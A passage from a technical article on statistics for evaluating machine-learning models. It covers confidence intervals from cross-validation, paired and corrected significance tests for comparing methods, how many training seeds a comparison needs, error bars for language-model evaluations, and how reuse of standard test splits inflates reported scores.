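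The proof assumes a linear true relationship, normally distributed noise with constant variance, and squared error as the score. In simulations with logistic regression, a linear method for classification, the cross-validation estimate was weakly related to the fitted model's error and again slightly closer to the average error across training sets. The relationship was also weak with regularisation, which keeps the coefficients small. When there are far more observations than inputs, the two errors are so close that the distinction hardly matters.

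Neural networks have no such separation between coefficients and residuals, but the example is still a good reason not to treat a cross-validation score as a measurement of the particular network a company plans to deploy.

### How often the usual intervals miss

Bates and colleagues also tested the usual interval, which treats all the cross-validation errors as independent. In one simulation, they fitted a logistic regression to 90 observations with 1,000 inputs, only four of which affected the outcome. The 90% intervals should have missed the true error 10% of the time, but they missed it 31% of the time. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

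The problem also occurs in less extreme cases. For ordinary least squares with 20 inputs, the usual intervals were unreliable with fewer than about 400 observations.

Their remedy is also called nested cross-validation, but it is different from the nested design for tuning hyperparameters. Here the inner loop measures how far cross-validation estimates tend to be from the truth. With ten folds, the procedure is:

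1. Set one fold aside and run nine-fold cross-validation on the rest.
2. Train a model on all nine folds and calculate its average error on the fold that was set aside.
3. Square the difference between the two results.
4. Estimate how much of that squared difference comes from the small size of the held-out fold, using the variance of its errors divided by the number of items.
5. Repeat for every fold and for many random divisions of the data, then subtract the average of step 4 from the average of step 3.

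The remainder estimates the mean squared error of cross-validation. If the squared differences average 25 (a typical gap of 5 points) and the held-out folds account for 16, the remainder is 9 and the standard error is 3 points. Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem does not apply because the method trains many extra models on smaller parts of the data. The estimate is unbiased for cross-validation on nine-tenths of the data, so Bates and colleagues rescale it slightly for the full dataset.

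They tested the method on simulated data and on small samples from two real datasets, using the rest of each real dataset to find the true error. The real tasks were predicting crime rates in US communities and distinguishing corn from oats in radar and optical images. The table shows how often 90% intervals missed the error of the model trained on the whole sample. The single split used 80% of the sample for training and 20% for testing.

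| Data | Sample size | Usual cross-validation interval | Nested interval | Single-split interval | Width of nested interval relative to usual one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 20 inputs | 100 | 18% | 8% | 13% | 1.2 |
| Crime rates | 50 | 24% | 14% | 34% | 2.8 |
| Crime rates | 100 | 17% | 9% | 25% | 1.5 |
| Crops | 50 | 14% | 8% | 35% | 1.2 |
| Crops | 100 | 12% | 9% | 19% | 1.5 |

The nested intervals were closest to the intended 10% in every row. The single-split intervals were about twice as wide as the usual ones and still did worst on the real data, because the test sets contained only 10 or 20 items. The simple interval for a fixed split therefore needs a larger test set than a researcher with 50 items has.

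Nested cross-validation requires training about 1,000 times as many models as ordinary cross-validation. For the logistic regression with 90 observations, the nested procedure took about 10 seconds on a personal computer. For a network that takes 7 hours to train, like the standard camera-trap model in WILDS, it would take about 10,000 runs, or eight years on one processor.

### Comparisons of interval methods since 2020

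In 2020, Pierre Bayle and colleagues constructed intervals for the average true error of the k models that cross-validation trained, rather than for a model trained on all the data or for the procedure in general. They proved that these intervals are valid in large samples if the learning procedure is stable, meaning that removing one training example hardly changes the result. Bates and colleagues warn that this condition may fail with small samples or many inputs. It is also doubtful for deep networks, since Summers and Dinneen found that changing one weight by the smallest possible amount altered about a tenth of a network's answers.

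*Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* (Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 interval methods on 19 tabular problems with up to seven learning algorithms, and Bayle's method was among those that performed very well. The researchers found only two papers that prove a practical method valid in large samples, and both cover only single splits and k-fold cross-validation. The proofs are also for substitute targets, such as the error of models trained on less than the full dataset. Most other methods adjust simple formulas and have no proof of validity.

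They also point out that the theory behind all these methods assumes the same data always produce the same model, which is false for a network trained with a new seed in each fold. Their experiments did include algorithms with random elements, such as random forests, so the intervals may still be usable. But the theory doesn't guarantee that the interval for a cross-validated deep network accounts for seed variance correctly.

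Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2024), in *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?*, question whether k-fold cross-validation is worth the computation. They compare it with the "plug-in" method, which measures a model's error on its own training data. The plug-in estimate is too low because the model has already seen the answers, while the cross-validation estimate is too high because each model trains on less data. They prove that, for a broad class of models, plug-in confidence intervals are at least as reliable as k-fold intervals when the sample is large.

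Whether the interval contains the true error depends on how quickly the bias shrinks compared with the interval's width, which is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Five-fold cross-validation trains each model on only four-fifths of the data. For a method that learns slowly, the resulting bias shrinks more slowly than the interval, so more data make the interval less likely to contain the true error. In one simulation with random forests, going from 2,400 to 9,600 observations reduced the bias of five-fold cross-validation by about a quarter but the width of the interval by more than half.

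The table shows how often 90% intervals contained the true error of the model trained on the full sample.

| Method | Observations | Plug-in | Five-fold | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1,200 | 77% | 55% | 78% |
| Ridge regression | 4,800 | 88% | 89% | 89% |
| Random forest | 2,400 | 77% | 66% | 72% |
| Random forest | 9,600 | 85% | 42% | 90% |
| Nearest neighbours, few neighbours | 2,400 | 0% | 76% | 92% |
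| Nearest neighbours, few neighbours | 9,600 | 0% | 66% | 89% |

Leave-one-out consistently did well with the larger samples because each model trains on all the data except one item, but it needs as many training runs as there are observations. Iyengar and colleagues add that k-fold cross-validation at least errs on the conservative side, which can be a reason to prefer it when overconfidence would be dangerous.

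Their recommendation of the plug-in method doesn't extend to deep learning. The proof requires smooth loss functions, stable models and a fixed number of inputs, and their examples are linear models, nearest neighbours and forests. The last two rows of the table are closer to what would happen with a large network. A prediction that averages only a few neighbours depends heavily on each training example, and the plug-in interval never contained the true error. A network that has memorised its training photographs makes no errors on them, so its plug-in interval would run from 0% to 0%, however badly it did on new photographs.

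## How can one tell whether method A beats method B?

Two methods tested on the same items share some of their error. If the items happen to be easy, both scores come out too high, and much of that error cancels in the difference between them. The difference can therefore be more precise than either score, if the calculation uses the pairing.

### Pairing the test items

Suppose two trained models, A and B, answer the same 10,000 test items. A scores 95.0% and B scores 95.3%. The simplest check is to calculate a binomial standard error for each score and combine them, which gives a standard error of 0.30 points for the difference. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives z = 0.99. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because that happens only 5% of the time when there is no real difference. By this calculation, B's lead could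 easily be chance.

The calculation treats the two scores as if they came from different test sets. In reality, an item that is hard for A is usually hard for B too. The researcher can see this by counting the items in four groups:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 9,400 | 100 |
| A wrong | 130 | 370 |

The 9,770 items on which both models are right or both are wrong give no information about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 230. If the models were equally accurate, each of these items would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. The test asks how unusual a result of 130 to 100 would be in 230 tosses:

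$$z=\frac{130-100}{\sqrt{130+100}}=1.98$$

The difference is now barely significant. The benefit of pairing depends on how many errors the two models share, as the next table shows for the same two scores.

| Items both models get wrong | Only A right | Only B right | z, ignoring the pairing | z, McNemar's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 470 | 0 | 30 | 0.99 | 5.48 |
| 370 | 100 | 130 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
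| 24 | 446 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The last row is roughly what would happen if the models' errors were unrelated. Only then is the unpaired calculation right.

Whether a result this close to the threshold is significant also depends on which version of the test the researcher uses. Dietterich gives a version with a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference in counts because counts are whole numbers. This lowers z to 1.91, which is not significant. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (2013) compares the variants and favours the uncorrected test or a "mid-p" version over the exact coin-toss calculation, which is too cautious. In this example, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 130 to 100 is about 4.8% by the uncorrected and mid-p versions and 5.6% by the exact one. It would be unwise to base a claim on the difference between these figures.

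McNemar's test compares two trained models, not the learning procedures that produced them. It tests whether B's weights are better than A's on the population the test items come from. Dietterich warns that the test does not measure variation from the training set or from randomness in training, so a researcher should use it to compare procedures only if both kinds of variation are probably small.

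### The classical tests for learning procedures

To compare methods, researchers usually train each one several times and apply a t-test, which divides the average difference in performance by its standard error and compares the result with Student's t-distribution. The test requires independent differences, which resampling a single dataset does not produce.

Dietterich measured the type I error and power of five tests. The type I error is how often a test declares a difference when there is none, and the power is how often it detects a real one. The target for the type I error was 5%.

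In the first experiment, Dietterich simulated two learning algorithms with the same overall error rate. Algorithm A made more errors on one half of the population and B on the other, so a sample that happened to contain too many items from one half made one algorithm look better. The second experiment used real algorithms, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour method, on three classification tasks. Dietterich weakened the better algorithm on each task until both were equally accurate, so any significant difference was a false positive.

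| Test | Training runs per method | Main weakness | Type I error (target 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of two proportions (unpaired) | 1 | Treats two scores on the same items as independent | Too high in some simulations, acceptable on real tasks |
| McNemar's test | 1 | Leaves out variation from training | Never above the target |
| Resampled t-test, 30 random splits | 30 | Training and test sets overlap | Far above the target |
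| 10-fold cross-validated t-test | 10 | Training sets overlap | Up to about twice the target |
| 5×2cv t-test | 10 | Trains on only half the data | Acceptable |

The resampled t-test was the most popular test in machine learning when Dietterich concluded that nobody should use it. Its type I error rate rose with the number of splits. If a dataset happens to favour one algorithm, most of its random splits will too, so a test that treats the splits as independent becomes more likely to give a significant result as splits are added.

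The 10-fold t-test was the most powerful, so Dietterich thought it could still be useful when missing a real difference would be worse than a false alarm. The tests with an acceptable type I error had little power on these small datasets. On a letter-recognition task, they detected a difference of ten percentage points only about a third of the time.

The 5×2cv test repeats two-fold cross-validation five times. Each repetition splits the data in half, trains both methods on each half and tests them on the other, which gives two differences. If $s_i^2$ is the variance estimated from the two differences in repetition $i$, and $d_1$ is the very first difference, the statistic is

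$$t=\frac{d_1}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}s_i^2}}$$

The researcher compares the 5×2cv statistic with a t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, for which the threshold is 2.57. Dietterich used a single difference in the numerator because the average over the folds was occasionally far from the truth, which caused the false alarms. With a single difference, however, reshuffling the data can change the numerator and the test's outcome. Alpaydin (1999), in *Combined 5 X 2 Cv F Test*, found that the outcome could depend on factors that should not affect it, and proposed a version that combines several statistics. In simulations, this version had a lower type I error and more power.

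Dietterich recommended McNemar's test for algorithms that a researcher can run only once and the 5×2cv test for those that can run ten times. Dietterich based this advice on experiments with three datasets and two algorithms, neither of which was a neural network, and called the conclusions tentative.

### The corrected t-test

Nadeau and Bengio's correction, which the previous section applied to a single score, works in the same way for differences. If $\bar d$ is the average difference between the methods over $K$ random splits and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences, the corrected statistic is

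$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}}$$

For ten splits with 90% of the data for training and 10% for testing, the correction raises the term under the root from 0.100 to 0.211, which increases the standard error by a factor of 1.45. If B beats A by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the ordinary t-statistic is 2.6, which is above the threshold of 2.26 for ten splits, but the corrected t-statistic is only 1.8.

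If the approximation behind the correction were exact, the ordinary test would produce false positives about 15% of the time with ten such splits, 33% with 30 and 57% with 100.

Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, checked the corrected resampled t-test on 500 samples of 300 items from the letter-recognition data, again with a decision tree and a weakened nearest-neighbour method. The ordinary resampled t-test had a type I error far above the 10% target, while the corrected test's was close to it. The corrected test was also more powerful than 5×2cv because it averages over many splits, although using more than 15 splits added little.

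Nadeau and Bengio's results disagree with Dietterich's on one point. A t-test on a single split, which is closely related to McNemar's test, also raised too many false alarms. One possible reason is that Nadeau and Bengio used half of each sample for training and half for testing, whereas Dietterich used two thirds and one third. A smaller training set makes the choice of training examples matter more, and a larger test set reduces the variation from the choice of test examples, which is the variation the t-test measures.

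The corrected test needs no extra training, so it is a reasonable default for anyone who has already run both methods on the same splits.

### Many datasets and many methods

A method that wins on one dataset may not win on others. The usual reference for comparisons across datasets is a 2006 paper by Janez Demšar, who recommended rank-based tests because a one-point gain means something different at 60% accuracy than at 99%. For two methods, he recommended the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which ranks the datasets by the size of the difference between the methods, ignoring its sign, and then adds up the ranks separately for the datasets each method won. For more than two methods, the Friedman test ranks the methods within each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain.

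The sample size for these tests is the number of datasets. Bouthillier and colleagues note that machine-learning papers typically use only three to five, which leaves little power. With five datasets, the two-sided Wilcoxon test cannot reach significance at the 5% level, because one of two equal methods would win on all five with probability 2 × 0.5⁵, or 6.3%. With six datasets, the figure is 3.1%. For small collections, Bouthillier and colleagues mention the alternative of accepting a method only if it improves on every dataset after a correction for multiple tests. That correction becomes severe when there are many datasets.

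Demšar's tests also use one score per dataset and leave out how uncertain each score is. *Is the Best Better?* (Szymański and Gorman, 2020) uses a Bayesian model that includes this uncertainty. The model takes the differences between A's and B's scores in repeated cross-validation on every dataset, allows for the correlation between them, and estimates the probabilities that, on a new dataset, A is better, B is better, or the two are practically equivalent. The researcher has to decide in advance which differences are too small to matter. A significance test can't give the probability of equivalence, because it may fail to find a difference only for lack of data.

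Szymański and Gorman applied the model to six part-of-speech taggers, using 20 repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation on two collections of news text. Under the model, a tagger from 2000 had a 16% chance of beating a neural tagger from 2018 on a new dataset. The chance is probably that high because two datasets provide little evidence about a third, however often the researcher splits them.

The more pairs of methods a researcher tests, the more likely a false alarm becomes. Burns, Zalte and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Foundation Models from Classical Molecular Descriptors*, used Tukey's test, which adjusts for the number of pairs. They ran each model five times on each of 28 molecular-property benchmarks. A model "won" a benchmark if it had the best score or if the test could not distinguish it from the best. Their own model won 21 of the 28 and a random forest won 19. On some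 benchmarks, every model won. This way of counting produces more wins on noisy benchmarks, because the test is less able to distinguish models when their scores vary more.

### How many seeds does a comparison need?

With a fixed split, the usual comparison is a t-test on the scores from several seeds. Suppose A averages 95.0% and B 95.3% over five seeds each, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points for both. The standard error of the difference is $0.20\sqrt{2/5}=0.13$ points, which gives a t of 2.4. The threshold for two groups of five is 2.31, so the difference is barely significant.

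A researcher can estimate in advance how many seeds are necessary. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\delta$ is the true difference, the number of seeds per method for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level is approximately

$$K=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here 1.96 is the threshold for significance and 0.84 is the extra margin that gives 80% power. When the formula gives a small number of seeds, using the t-distribution adds one or two more. The table shows the formula's results for the standard deviations from earlier sections.

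| Experiment | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | Difference to detect (points) | Seeds per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picard, CIFAR-10, longer training | 0.20 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Picard, CIFAR-10, longer training | 0.20 | 0.3 | 7 |
| Picard, CIFAR-10, longer training | 0.20 | 0.1 | 63 |
| WILDS, tissue images | 6.4 | 5 | 26 |
| Jordan, larger BERT | 2.24 | 1 | 79 |

With five seeds per method, a researcher has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the methods only if it is about two standard deviations or more. That is 0.4 points for Picard's networks and 4.5 points for the larger BERT. Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many seeds.

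It might seem possible to gain precision by pairing the seeds, comparing A with seed 1 to B with seed 1, and so on. The variance of a difference between paired scores is

$$\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

so pairing helps only if the correlation $\rho$ between the paired scores is positive. Two architectures use the random numbers differently. If A has a million weights and B has two million, the same sequence of numbers fills different layers, and every later draw from that sequence differs as well. Separate seeds for each source of randomness would let the researcher give both methods the same order of examples, but even this probably achieves little. A one-bit change to a single weight was enough for nearly the full variation between runs in Summers and Dinneen's experiment, so two different networks with the same data order should end up with nearly independent run-specific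 errors.

Pairing by seed number also has a small drawback. With five pairs, the paired test uses only five differences, so its threshold is 2.78 instead of the unpaired test's 2.31. Pairing is more useful if the seed also determines the data split, because both methods then train and test on the same items in each round, which removes much of the variation that comes from the split.

### Counting seeds and test items together

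The t-test over seeds does not account for the choice of test items, so with enough seeds almost any difference will be significant, even one that exists only because the test set happens to contain items that suit B. McNemar's test accounts for the choice of test items, but it uses only one model from each method and so does not measure variation between seeds.

A researcher who saves every model's answers can do both. The results form a table with one row for each run and one column for each test item, and statisticians call the two sources "crossed" because every run answers every item. If each method has $K$ runs and there are $n$ items, the variance of the difference between the averages is

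$$\frac{2\tau^2}{K}+\frac{\omega^2}{n}+\frac{2\nu^2}{nK}$$

In this formula, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of a method's true accuracy across seeds. The variance $\omega^2$ measures how much B's average advantage over A varies from item to item, and $\nu^2$ measures how much a method's answer to the same item varies between runs. As with a single score, extra seeds do not shrink the middle term.

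The 230 disagreements in the worked example imply that $\omega^2+2\nu^2$ is about 0.023. Suppose half of this comes from lasting differences between the methods and half from chance in each run, and that $\tau$ is 0.03 points, as Jordan estimated for networks trained to convergence.

| Runs per method | Standard error from the seeds alone (points) | Standard error from seeds and items (points) | z for a gap of 0.3 points |
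|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not available | 0.16 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 2.7 |

With five runs, the t-test over seeds would understate the standard error by more than half.

A two-way bootstrap is one common way to estimate the combined uncertainty from real results. The researcher draws a new set of runs at random with replacement for each method, draws a new set of items in the same way, and recalculates the difference between the methods. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms an interval. Both methods must get the same items in each repetition, or the benefit of pairing is lost. The interval tends to be slightly too wide, by about 10% to 15% in this example, because the procedure counts the chance variation in individual answers more than once. Five runs are also very few to draw from.

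The alternative is a model with crossed random effects, which estimates the separate variances and calculates the standard error from them. Dietterich describes a 1990s version by the DELVE project, which studied ways to assess learning methods. The project divided a large dataset into several separate training sets and one test set, trained each algorithm on every training set, and fitted a model with terms for the algorithm, the training set and each test item. Because the training sets did not overlap, this design also measured the effect of the training data.

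### Requiring a win in 75% of runs

A significant difference may still be too small to matter, since enough runs will make any difference significant. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore propose a rule based on how often one method beats the other. The researcher:

1. trains A and B on the same series of data splits, with new seeds each time;
2. counts the share of splits on which A scores higher, which estimates the probability that A wins;
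3. uses a bootstrap to put a confidence interval around this share;
4. concludes that A is better if the lower end of the interval is above 50% and the upper end is above 75%.

Requiring the lower end of the interval for A's win rate to be above 50% reduces the risk that A's lead is due to chance. Requiring the upper end to be above 75% excludes cases in which the data show that A's advantage is too small to count. A can pass without winning three quarters of the observed runs, since 33 wins out of 50 give an interval of about 53% to 79%.

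If the two methods' scores are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, one method has a 75% chance of beating the other when its mean score is 0.95 standard deviations higher. For a standard deviation of 0.30 points, that is a difference of 0.29 points. Bouthillier and colleagues chose 75% because it separated benchmark noise from published improvements reasonably well on their five tasks, but they say that each research community should set its own value.

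They tested the rule by simulating scores for two imaginary methods from the means and variances they had measured on the five tasks. They varied the true probability that A wins from 40% to 100% and compared three ways of deciding whether A beats B.

| Way of deciding | False alarms when there is no real improvement | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each method | about 10% | about 75% |
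| Average of 50 runs, with a fixed minimum gap | under 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of winning, 50 paired runs | about 5% | about 30% |

A "real improvement" here means a true winning probability above 75%. Single runs led to the worst decisions overall, with the most false alarms and many misses. Averages of 50 runs had the fewest false alarms but missed the most real improvements, because the rule required a minimum gap. Bouthillier and colleagues set that gap at about two standard deviations to match the typical size of published improvements, which is about twice the gap that a winning probability of 75% implies. They note that a t-test avoids this problem by setting its threshold from the measured variance and the number of runs. The simulation is strong evidence against judging by single runs or by a fixed gap, but it does not show that their rule is better than a t-test.

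The rule controlled its error rates reasonably well when the simulated researcher tuned only once, but it did better when the researcher tuned again for every run.

The main obstacle is having too few runs. The simulation used 50 pairs, while papers in the conference survey typically reported four results per model. By a simple coin-toss calculation, if a method truly wins 75% of the time, a researcher needs about 29 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that it does better than chance. With five pairs, even five wins are not significant, for the same reason that five datasets are too few for Demšar's test.

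Bouthillier and colleagues also note that their rule does not apply to models that a researcher receives already trained, through a paid service or in a competition. Only the test data can vary in that case.

### Models trained only once

Large language models are the most important example. Their developers rarely repeat the training, so other researchers have to compare them through their answers to the test questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, extends the paired approach to this setting. For each question $i$, the researcher subtracts model A's score from model B's to get a difference $d_i$. The standard error of the average difference $\bar d$ is

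$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}{n(n-1)}}$$

When every answer is either right or wrong, a paired test is almost the same as McNemar's test, but it also works for partial credit and for averages over several answers. Miller calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance, because the same questions tend to be hard even for unrelated models.

The formula needs a correction when questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage or translations of one problem, because the answers within a group are correlated. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds the products of the deviations $d_i-\bar d$ for every pair of questions in the same group. If questions come in groups of ten and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large as the simple formula gives, and the standard error is 1.9 times as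 large.

Language models add another source of noise, because they often choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this "prediction noise" from the "data noise" that comes from the choice of questions. In one example with a paired bootstrap, the difference between two models had a z of 1.7 with one prediction per question, and 3.5 after averaging each question's results over five consecutive training checkpoints. If the true difference stayed the same across the checkpoints, nearly all of the noise in this example must have been prediction noise, because averaging five independent values can raise z by a factor of at most 2.24.

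Pairing also makes it difficult to put error bars on a leaderboard. The standard error of a difference depends on how many errors the two models share, so it changes with the pair. Wang explains that, in general, no single error bar per model is right for every comparison, and instead calculates the standard error for every pair of models.

These corrections are not yet routine. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. A 95% interval would then contain the true value only about 57% to 76% of the time. The method in *A Calibrated Instrument* includes a useful check that compares two samples of answers from the same model. There is no real difference to find, so frequent significant results would mean that the standard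 errors are too small.

Even a perfect standard error of this kind covers only the two trained models being compared. It leaves out $2\tau^2$, the variance from the seed's effect on true accuracy, which more test questions can't reduce. Suppose a researcher trains two models by the same method, tests them on 10,000 questions, and finds that they disagree on 1,000. If the seed changes true accuracy by only 0.03 points, a paired test will find a significant difference about 5% of the time, as it should. If the seed changes true accuracy by 2.08 points, as Jordan estimated for the larger BERT, the test will find one about 83% of the time. The difference between the two models would be real, but it would come from their seeds rather than the training method.

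Two language models from different developers usually differ in their training data, size and tuning as well as their seeds, so a significant gap can't be credited to any one of these. A claim about a training method requires repeated runs, and if repeating the full-size run takes too much computation, smaller models trained the same way can give a rough estimate of $\tau$. That estimate may be too low for the large model, since van der Wal and colleagues found unusual runs only at the largest size when they repeated pretraining.

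## What happens when a whole field reuses the same split?

The tests in the previous section assume that the test items had no influence on the models. This is true of the first method scored on a benchmark, but it becomes less true as researchers learn from earlier papers which ideas did well on the same items. The result can be adaptive overfitting, in which scores on the shared test set rise faster than accuracy on the whole population, even though nobody trains on the test set.

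### How a shared test set misleads

Selection alone can produce apparent improvements. Suppose 100 research groups each try a change to a network that has no effect on its true accuracy. Each group trains once and tests on the same 10,000 images. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 points, as in Picard's longer CIFAR-10 runs, the best of the 100 will be about 0.5 points above the average. If only that group publishes, readers will see a half-point improvement.

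More seeds remove only part of this error, because every run uses the same test images, and each change to a method makes the network slightly better on some of them and slightly worse on others, whatever the seed. In the previous section's worked example, half of the variation behind the disagreements between two methods persisted across seeds. Even with unlimited seeds, the scores of 100 equally good methods like these would have a standard deviation of about 0.08 points, and the best would score about 0.2 points above the average.

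The error can grow much faster when people use old scores to build the next model, as Blum and Hardt (2015) showed in *The Ladder*, a paper on competition leaderboards. If someone submits 1,000 sets of coin-toss answers to a two-class test set of 10,000 items with hidden labels, the best set will score about 51.6%. But if they reverse the answers in every set that scored below 50%, then take a majority vote of all 1,000 sets on each item, the vote will score about 60% on this test set and 50% on any other.

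Few researchers would deliberately fit their models to the test set, but they copy learning rates, augmentations and architectures from the papers with the best scores. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes this as a kind of inheritance, in which each published model passes some information about the test set to newer ones. Others tune on the test data directly. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists well-known image and language projects that chose settings or checkpoints using the same data they reported results on.

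Keeping test labels secret slows the leak of information about the test set but doesn't stop it, because every reported score reveals a little. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition on abstract reasoning puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

### Six taggers and twenty random splits

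Language researchers have argued about this problem since *We need to talk about standard splits* (Gorman and Bedrick, 2019) tested it on part-of-speech taggers, which label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Gorman and Bedrick suspected that publication bias made the problem worse. The field defines the state of the art as the best score on the standard split and rarely publishes experiments that fail to improve on it.

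In "We Need to Talk about Standard Splits" (2019), Gorman and Bedrick collected nine part-of-speech taggers from 2000 to 2018 that had each claimed the best performance on the standard Penn Treebank split. Three would not compile or run. They retrained the other six on the standard split and got accuracies close to the published ones, with the same ranking. By McNemar's test, every difference between two taggers was significant.

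They then drew 20 random splits, with 80% of the sentences for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing, and retrained all six taggers on each. They did the same with OntoNotes, a collection that includes much of the same newspaper text with new labels. Because they compared each pair of taggers 20 times, they used the Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold for significance stricter.

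| Older tagger | Newer tagger | Accuracy on the standard split | Splits on which the newer one was significantly better, Penn Treebank | The same, OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TnT (2000) | Collins (2002) | 96.46% → 97.14% | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Collins (2002) | LAPOS (2011) | 97.14% → 97.22% | 20 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| LAPOS (2011) | Stanford (2011) | 97.22% → 97.35% | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Stanford (2011) | NLP4J (2016) | 97.35% → 97.42% | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
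| NLP4J (2016) | Flair (2018) | 97.42% → 97.74% | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Most of the ranking held, but the Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS almost disappeared. The stricter threshold can't fully explain this. On the standard split, Stanford led LAPOS by 0.13 points, while LAPOS led Collins by 0.08 and NLP4J led Stanford by 0.07. Both of those smaller leads were significant on nearly every random split of the Treebank. The standard test sections seem to have suited the Stanford tagger by chance. Stanford may still be very slightly better on the Treebank, where it scored below LAPOS on only two of the 20 splits, but on OntoNotes it scored below LAPOS on 14.

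Gorman and Bedrick recommended that anyone claiming a new state of the art also test on random splits. They admitted that this may not be feasible for everyone, because retraining Flair, the only neural network of the six taggers, took substantial grid computing resources.

Szymański and Gorman compared the same taggers using repeated cross-validation and the Bayesian model described in the previous section. They estimated an 82% chance that LAPOS and Stanford would be practically equivalent on a new dataset. That estimate depends on their definition of equivalence as a difference of less than about 0.2 points, a threshold larger than Stanford's lead on the standard split. They also found a 77% chance that Stanford would be better on words missing from the training data, so the two taggers are not interchangeable.

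### Are random splits too optimistic as well?

All the taggers scored slightly higher on the random splits than on the standard one. Gorman and Bedrick attributed this to shuffling individual sentences. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" appears 15 times in a single training document and only once in the test set. A random shuffle would spread such a document's sentences over both sets, so the tagger would be trained on the word before being tested on it.

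In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020), Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues argued that random splits overestimate performance on new text. They compared several ways of testing on seven language tasks. One was an adversarial split, which makes the test set as different as possible from the training set. Another was to test on new samples from similar sources. For the emoji, headline and news tasks, they held back the most recent part of the original dataset. For the tagging task, the new samples were articles from the Xinhua news agency instead of the *Wall Street Journal*.

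The table shows the fraction of a simple baseline's error that each model removed, so 0 means no better than the baseline and 1 means perfect. For translation quality, it shows the size of the error instead, so lower is better.

| Task | Standard split | Random splits | Adversarial splits | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Detecting which word a sentence contains | 0.520 | 0.527 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
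| Detecting swapped words | 0.800 | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Estimating translation quality (error) | 0.502 | 0.626 | 0.711 | 0.767 |
| Predicting emojis | none | 0.125 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Classifying news | none | 0.681 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

Random splits overestimated performance on all seven tasks, and adversarial splits did so on four. The largest drop was from 0.81 to 0.45, in detecting swapped words. If the baseline accuracy is 50%, these figures correspond to accuracies of about 90% and 73%.

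The ranking of two taggers also reversed between random splits and the Xinhua articles. Søgaard and colleagues removed the last layer of their tagger, a conditional random field (CRF), which chooses the labels of a sentence jointly. On random splits, the full tagger scored 0.962 and the tagger without the CRF scored 0.952, so the layer seemed to help. On the Xinhua articles, the full tagger scored 0.927 and the tagger without the CRF scored significantly higher, at 0.930.

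The two papers partly address different questions. A random split estimates how well a method would do on more text like the corpus, while testing on new samples also measures the effect of a change in source or period. Søgaard and colleagues argue that users would expect a tagger to cope with text from another newspaper. Their evidence about scores is strong, but their evidence about rankings is weak because they compared two models on only one task.

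Liu and Dorr (2024) studied rankings more systematically in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*. The task was to divide words into meaningful parts, such as "avocado" and "s", in 19 languages. They set aside between 10% and 50% of each language's words as new test data, then split the rest for training and evaluation, either at random or adversarially. They trained four models on each split and checked whether the models ranked the same on the evaluation words as on the new ones.

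| How they chose the new words | Rankings that matched, random splits | Rankings that matched, adversarial splits |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 91.47% | 90.26% |
| To differ from the training words | 78.67% | 75.79% |

Random splits did slightly better in both cases. The scores themselves were most accurate when the split resembled the new data. When the new words were chosen at random, random splits predicted the scores almost exactly and adversarial splits underestimated them. When the new words were deliberately different, both kinds of split overestimated the scores, by an average of 0.15 for random splits and 0.09 for adversarial ones.

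This experiment was an easy test of rankings because the best model led the second by about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Liu and Dorr treated the two most common rankings as the same. Their new words came from the original datasets, so the experiment didn't test a change of source, which was the main concern of Søgaard and colleagues.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

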